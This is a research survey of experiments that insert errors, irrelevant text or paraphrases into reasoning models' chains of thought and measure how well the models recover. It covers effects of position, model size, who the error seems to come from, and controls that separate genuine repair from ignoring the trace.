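In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open reasoning models on problems that every model had already solved (600 in competition math, 231 in science and 326 in logic). They cut each model's own trace at five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and made one of seven changes. Four changes inserted a correct step by another model, a wrong step, a made-up mathematical fact or random characters. Two replaced a step with a Wikipedia paragraph or the start of a trace on another topic,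 and one paraphrased everything up to the cut. The model then continued eight times, and they counted it as robust if at least five answers were right.

Most models were robust on nearly every problem, whatever the change. The two strongest, EXAONE-Deep-32B and QwQ-32B, stayed above 99% even after five wrong steps interspersed with their own reasoning. Early changes did more harm than late ones. The smallest model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1, was the least robust.

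Paraphrasing lowered accuracy most consistently, although it kept the content of the trace. Von Recum and colleagues think this happened because paraphrasing removed expressions of doubt. About 15% of sentences in untouched traces expressed doubt, compared with 7% in the paraphrased text, and the models continued in the same confident style, with 8%. After the other changes, doubt rose sharply and returned to normal within about five sentences. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the paraphrase replaced the whole trace up to the cut, while the other changes affected only one step.

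Adding the word "Wait" after the inserted text helped mainly when that text was off topic. On the logic problems, it raised the share of robust results by 20.5 percentage points when an unrelated opening was placed 10% of the way through the trace, but by only 0.9 points when a wrong step was placed there.

Recovery can make the trace much longer even when the answer is right. The table shows the change in trace length, excluding the inserted text.

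| Model | Correct step added | Wrong step added | Wikipedia text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +14% | +32% | +665% | −37% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | +1% | +10% | +54% | −62% |
| QwQ-32B | +8% | +16% | +167% | −44% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | +404% | +390% | +625% | +331% |

The correct step serves as a control. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote about five times as much after a correct step as in its original trace, and slightly less than that after a wrong one, so the error itself can't explain the increase. A wrong step added an average of 58% to the length across all nine models, but only 16% when Phi-4-reasoning-plus is excluded. Most of these models therefore needed little extra text to repair one wrong step, but much more to get past irrelevant text.

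### Errors in a solution from someone else

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models part of a reference solution to complete, and found that models did worse when that part contained wrong arithmetic. The problems were grade-school problems from GSM8K, with 100 used for each of five types of flaw. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with completing the correct version.

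| Model | Wrong arithmetic | Changed units | False claim | Skipped steps | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | −58 | −33 | −7 | −15 | −6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −56 | −11 | −7 | 0 | +2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −35 | −7 | −17 | −3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −25 | −20 | +2 | 0 | −4 |
| GPT-5.2 | −7 | −8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1 | −2 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Average of all 13 | −18 | −9 | −3 | −2 | 0 |

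On one problem, the altered solution added 42 and 14 to get 54. GPT-4o-mini accepted the sum and halved it, getting 27 instead of 28. On another problem, Gemini 3 Flash pointed out the mistake, recalculated the value and got the right answer.

The flaws differ in severity. The wrong arithmetic replaced a value that the model needed, whereas the false claims ("the problem author thinks 14 − 12 = 4") came after the correct equation. The extra steps left the correct solution in place, and in one example the partial solution already stated the answer, so the small losses from extra steps don't show that these models can ignore all irrelevant text. The results for changed units are also hard to interpret, because some questions didn't say which unit the answer should use. With only 100 problems per flaw, differences of a few points may be due to chance.

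### Starting on the wrong problem

Irrelevant text does far more harm when it opens the trace. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested five versions of R1 with 7 to 70 billion parameters on math, science and programming problems. Before the model could write anything, they started its trace with one of four kinds of text:

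- rambling with no information about the problem
- reasoning about an unrelated question
- reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question
- a wrong solution to the right question

The researchers also showed the models the same texts separately and asked whether each text was useful. Large models were nearly perfect at identifying reasoning about an unrelated question, but their accuracy fell steeply when their own trace began with that reasoning. All the models were poor at identifying wrong solutions, which is harder because it requires checking the work.

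Yang and colleagues read samples of the 70-billion-parameter model's responses to short irrelevant openings. In 28 of 30 failures, it kept working on the irrelevant question. It reconsidered at least once in 29 of the 30, but only to check a detail of the wrong problem. Of 30 successes, 16 came after it identified in its trace that it was on the wrong question, nine came from returning to the right question in its final response, and five were lucky guesses.

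Telling the models to look for mistakes had almost no effect. Ending the inserted text with "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points when that text was a wrong solution or full-length reasoning about an altered question. Even then, accuracy was at most about half its level without the inserted text. These insertions were especially hard to overcome because they were complete solutions, often with a final answer, so the model had to reopen a problem that already appeared solved.

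Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, took problems that a model could solve, cut its trace at the start or at 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of its length, and added the first fifth of its trace for a different problem. On math problems that all 15 of their models normally solved in eight out of eight attempts, the models recovered 74.9% of the time on average. On programming problems, they recovered 59.1% of the time.

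Insertions at the very start of the trace hurt recovery much more than insertions 20% of the way through, although models mostly restate the question at the start and rarely do much problem-solving. When Li and Goyal kept the first paragraph of the original trace, 13 of the 15 models recovered more than 83.5% of the time. Restating the question in the trace helped the models return to it, and having it in the prompt was apparently not enough. This also helps explain why Yang and colleagues' results differ from those of von Recum and colleagues, who always kept the first part of the model's own trace or a paraphrase of it.

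Li and Goyal also tested the reverse case by starting weaker models' traces with a stronger model's correct reasoning, on math problems the weaker models almost never solved. The weaker models then answered correctly 27% of the time on average, but 19% of the openings already contained the correct answer. Some models started from a correct answer in the opening and still ended with a wrong one. So a model that follows irrelevant text may still make poor use of helpful text.

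### Starting from the model's own failed attempt

Having a model continue from its own failed attempt is a more realistic test, and models do poorly on it. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) took 2024 AIME problems that a model solved only some of the time, kept the first 15% of a wrong response, and had the model continue from there 16 times. Accuracy was nearly 20 points lower than when the model started fresh. The test used only ten problems per model, but *Well Begun, Half Done* (2025) found a similar effect, with losses of up to 27.5% after the first 15% of a wrong response and gains of up to 20.2% after the first 15% of a right one. Adding "wait" or "however" to the bad openings did not help the models recover.

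These openings may contain no false statement for the model to find, because the model may only have chosen a method that rarely works. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a related pattern, in which a model makes a wrong assumption early and spends the rest of the trace defending it. In one geometry problem, the model wrongly assumed that several points lay on a circle. The paper's remedy is to delete the trace from the wrong assumption onward and restart from what remains, so the model doesn't have to overcome the error.

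A single flaw inserted late in a correct trace usually does less harm than an early one, because the trace already contains more sound work. The effect reverses when a model has to continue from part of a failed trace, because a later cut leaves more bad work in place. Kim and colleagues observed that accuracy tends to fall toward zero as the model has to keep more of its own wrong response, though not always steadily.

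### Whose mistake it appears to be

Models correct a mistake more readily when it appears to come from someone else. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put identical errors either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own response, then compared how often the model reached the right answer:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's response / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

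A model's blind spot is the percentage drop in its accuracy when an error appears in its own response instead of the user's message. For example, a model that gets 80% right when the error is in the user's message and 28% right when the same error is in its own response has a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Lack of knowledge can't explain the gap, since these models could often correct the same error in the user's message. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average.

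This difference matters for *Fragile Thoughts*. The responses shown in the paper often refer to "the partial solution", so the models seem to have treated it as someone else's work. They might have missed more errors in text that looked like their own.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In five ordinary instruction datasets, the median example contained no words such as "wait" or "however". In one large set of reasoning traces, the median example contained 170, though those examples are also much longer. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples with corrections reduced the blind spot by 76%. Zhao and colleagues' small comparison also suggests that reasoning training helps, since damaged text hurt an ordinary Qwen model more than a reasoning one. But reasoning training doesn't guarantee good recovery. AM-Thinking-32B, the best of Li and Goyal's models at ordinary math problems, recovered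 only 33.4% of the time. Li and Goyal found that fine-tuning on correct traces from such a model passes on the weakness, while reinforcement learning can reduce it.

To recover, a model must correct an error as well as detect it. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) tested four ordinary models and concludes that the main obstacle is failing to detect errors while writing. But even when the models had the error's location, they solved fewer than 40% of the problems.

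### Do larger models recover better?

Larger models are clearly better at catching wrong arithmetic. In *Fragile Thoughts*, the share of its accuracy that a model kept after an arithmetic error rose by about 0.19 with each tenfold increase in parameters, compared with 0.03 for skipped steps and 0.006 for extra steps. The exact increases are uncertain because Aravindan and Kejriwal had to guess the sizes of several commercial models, but the gap between 3-billion-parameter models and the largest ones is too big to depend on those guesses.

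Von Recum and colleagues also had one model continue another's trace after a change at the 30% mark. QwQ-32B was robust on 97.1% of problems when it took over from the 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1, and on 99.3% when it continued its own trace. The small model was robust on 67.1% of problems when it took over from QwQ, and on 65.3% when it continued its own trace. The result therefore depended almost entirely on which model continued the trace. Some of the small model's failures may be unrelated to the flaws, because solving a problem once was enough to include it in the test, and a model can do that and still fail on most later attempts.

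Larger models can do worse than smaller ones when irrelevant text is placed in their trace. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the smallest version of R1 was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest after a short irrelevant opening, and two other model families showed similar trends. The larger models were more likely to continue in line with the inserted text. The difference shrank with longer openings and disappeared with full-length ones. Li and Goyal's results on shared math problems show the same decline with size in one model family but not in another.

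| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 98.4% (1.7B) | 85.9% (8B) | 71.8% (32B) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 60.6% (1.5B) | 73.5% (7B) | 69.8% (32B) |

Models within these families differ in training as well as size. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned to reason through reinforcement learning, while the two smaller ones learned from larger models' traces, so the decline may partly reflect training. Size seems to help most when the model has to check a calculation and least when it has to notice that it is answering the wrong question.

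### When high accuracy does not mean recovery

A model can also pass the test because it can solve the problem without its trace. Suppose researchers insert the same kind of error into traces for two sets of problems.

| Condition | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched trace | 95% | 95% |
| Flawed trace, then continue | 93% | 93% |
| Direct answer with no trace | 94% | 20% |

The flaw costs two points on both sets. On set B, the model can't do without written steps, so it must have repaired its reasoning or started over. On set A, it could have ignored the trace completely. The control that separates the two explanations is the direct answer. With it, researchers can calculate how much of the gain from reasoning survives the flaw:

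share kept = (accuracy after the flaw − direct accuracy) / (untouched accuracy − direct accuracy)

For set B, this is 73/75, or 97%. For set A, reasoning adds only one point, so the test provides almost no information about recovery.

The length of the model's continuation can help distinguish a repair from a fresh start. Suppose an untouched trace has 2,000 tokens and the flaw comes halfway through. If the model needs about 1,100 more tokens, it probably fixed the flaw and continued. If it needs 2,000, it may have solved the problem again from the beginning. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* also compares against the model's success rate when it starts from the question alone. If the model succeeds less often when it continues from the flawed trace, it would be better off discarding the trace.

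Von Recum and colleagues' main results don't include answers given without reasoning. A 1.5-billion-parameter model had solved every problem in their test, so the larger models may not have needed the full trace for some of them. This could make size seem to help recovery more than it does. Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that cutting a trace short often left the answer unchanged, especially in larger models, according to *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026).

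### How errors spread on easy and hard problems

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted an error into one step of a correct solution, removed everything after it and had the model continue. The table shows how often the final answer was wrong on tasks of different difficulty.

| Model | Grade-school math | Knowledge questions | Hard reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
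| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

For Gemma and Llama, errors spread more on the tasks they found harder. The math problems contained altered numbers or operations, while the other two sets contained false statements. To check whether this difference caused the pattern, Jia and Mu put false statements into the grade-school problems and altered numbers in hard arithmetic problems. Gemma's error rate was 6.5% on the grade-school problems and 64.5% on the hard arithmetic problems. But the kind of flaw still mattered on the hard arithmetic problems, where false statements led to wrong answers only 18.6% of the time. Flaws seem to do the most harm when they change something needed to solve a hard problem.

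The R1 model's low rates suggest that reasoning training helps, but its test was different. Jia and Mu altered the solution the model writes after its reasoning trace. If the finished trace was still in the text, the model could have copied the right values from it.

They classified 94.5% of Gemma's continuations on grade-school math as silent bypass, meaning that the model reached the right answer without mentioning the error. Their conclusion that the model ignores its own reasoning on easy tasks goes too far, because the model still wrote the remaining steps after the altered one. It may have recalculated the wrong number and used the result, in which case it may still have needed the written steps.

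It is also hard to distinguish silent bypass from correction. A judge model classified between 4% and 89% of the continuations with right answers as silent bypass, depending on its instructions. Two human raters agreed with each other on 97.4% of cases but with the original labels on only 76%, mostly because the judge had counted too many corrections. The measured share of wrong answers is more reliable, though probably too high for the hard reasoning tasks. In a random sample, the raters put it at 24% instead of 44%, still higher than for the easier tasks.

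### Recovery that does not appear in the trace

A model can leave an error in its trace uncorrected and still give the right answer. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) started traces with reasoning that contained an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6. On grade-school problems, three versions of R1 with 8 to 32 billion parameters finished their traces with a wrong result but then gave the right answer in 55–78% of cases. They corrected the error within the trace less than 6% of the time. Qwen3-4B corrected it within the trace more often, on 42.7% of the grade-school problems and 81.9% of the harder MATH-500 problems.

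To test whether the models had memorized the answers, Phan and colleagues used newly written problems. To test whether the models ignored the trace and solved the problem again from the question, they hid the question in one test, leaving only the flawed trace, and made the final response begin with "Based on my thinking above" in another. The effect persisted in all three tests. The right answer must therefore have come at least partly from information in the trace. The model may have redone the sum, since "3 + 4 = 6" still contains both numbers.

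This kind of recovery was much rarer when the models made their own mistakes. Without any inserted error, the 8-billion-parameter model ended its trace with a wrong result on 17.5% of the grade-school problems, and it still gave the right answer in only about one in nine of those cases. Tsui found something similar in models without reasoning training, which caught only 4.3–10.8% of their own earlier errors when the errors appeared in a user's message. Inserted errors are probably easier to fix because researchers usually put them into problems the model can already solve. A model's own errors are more common on problems it handles poorly, where it may be unable to produce a better answer.
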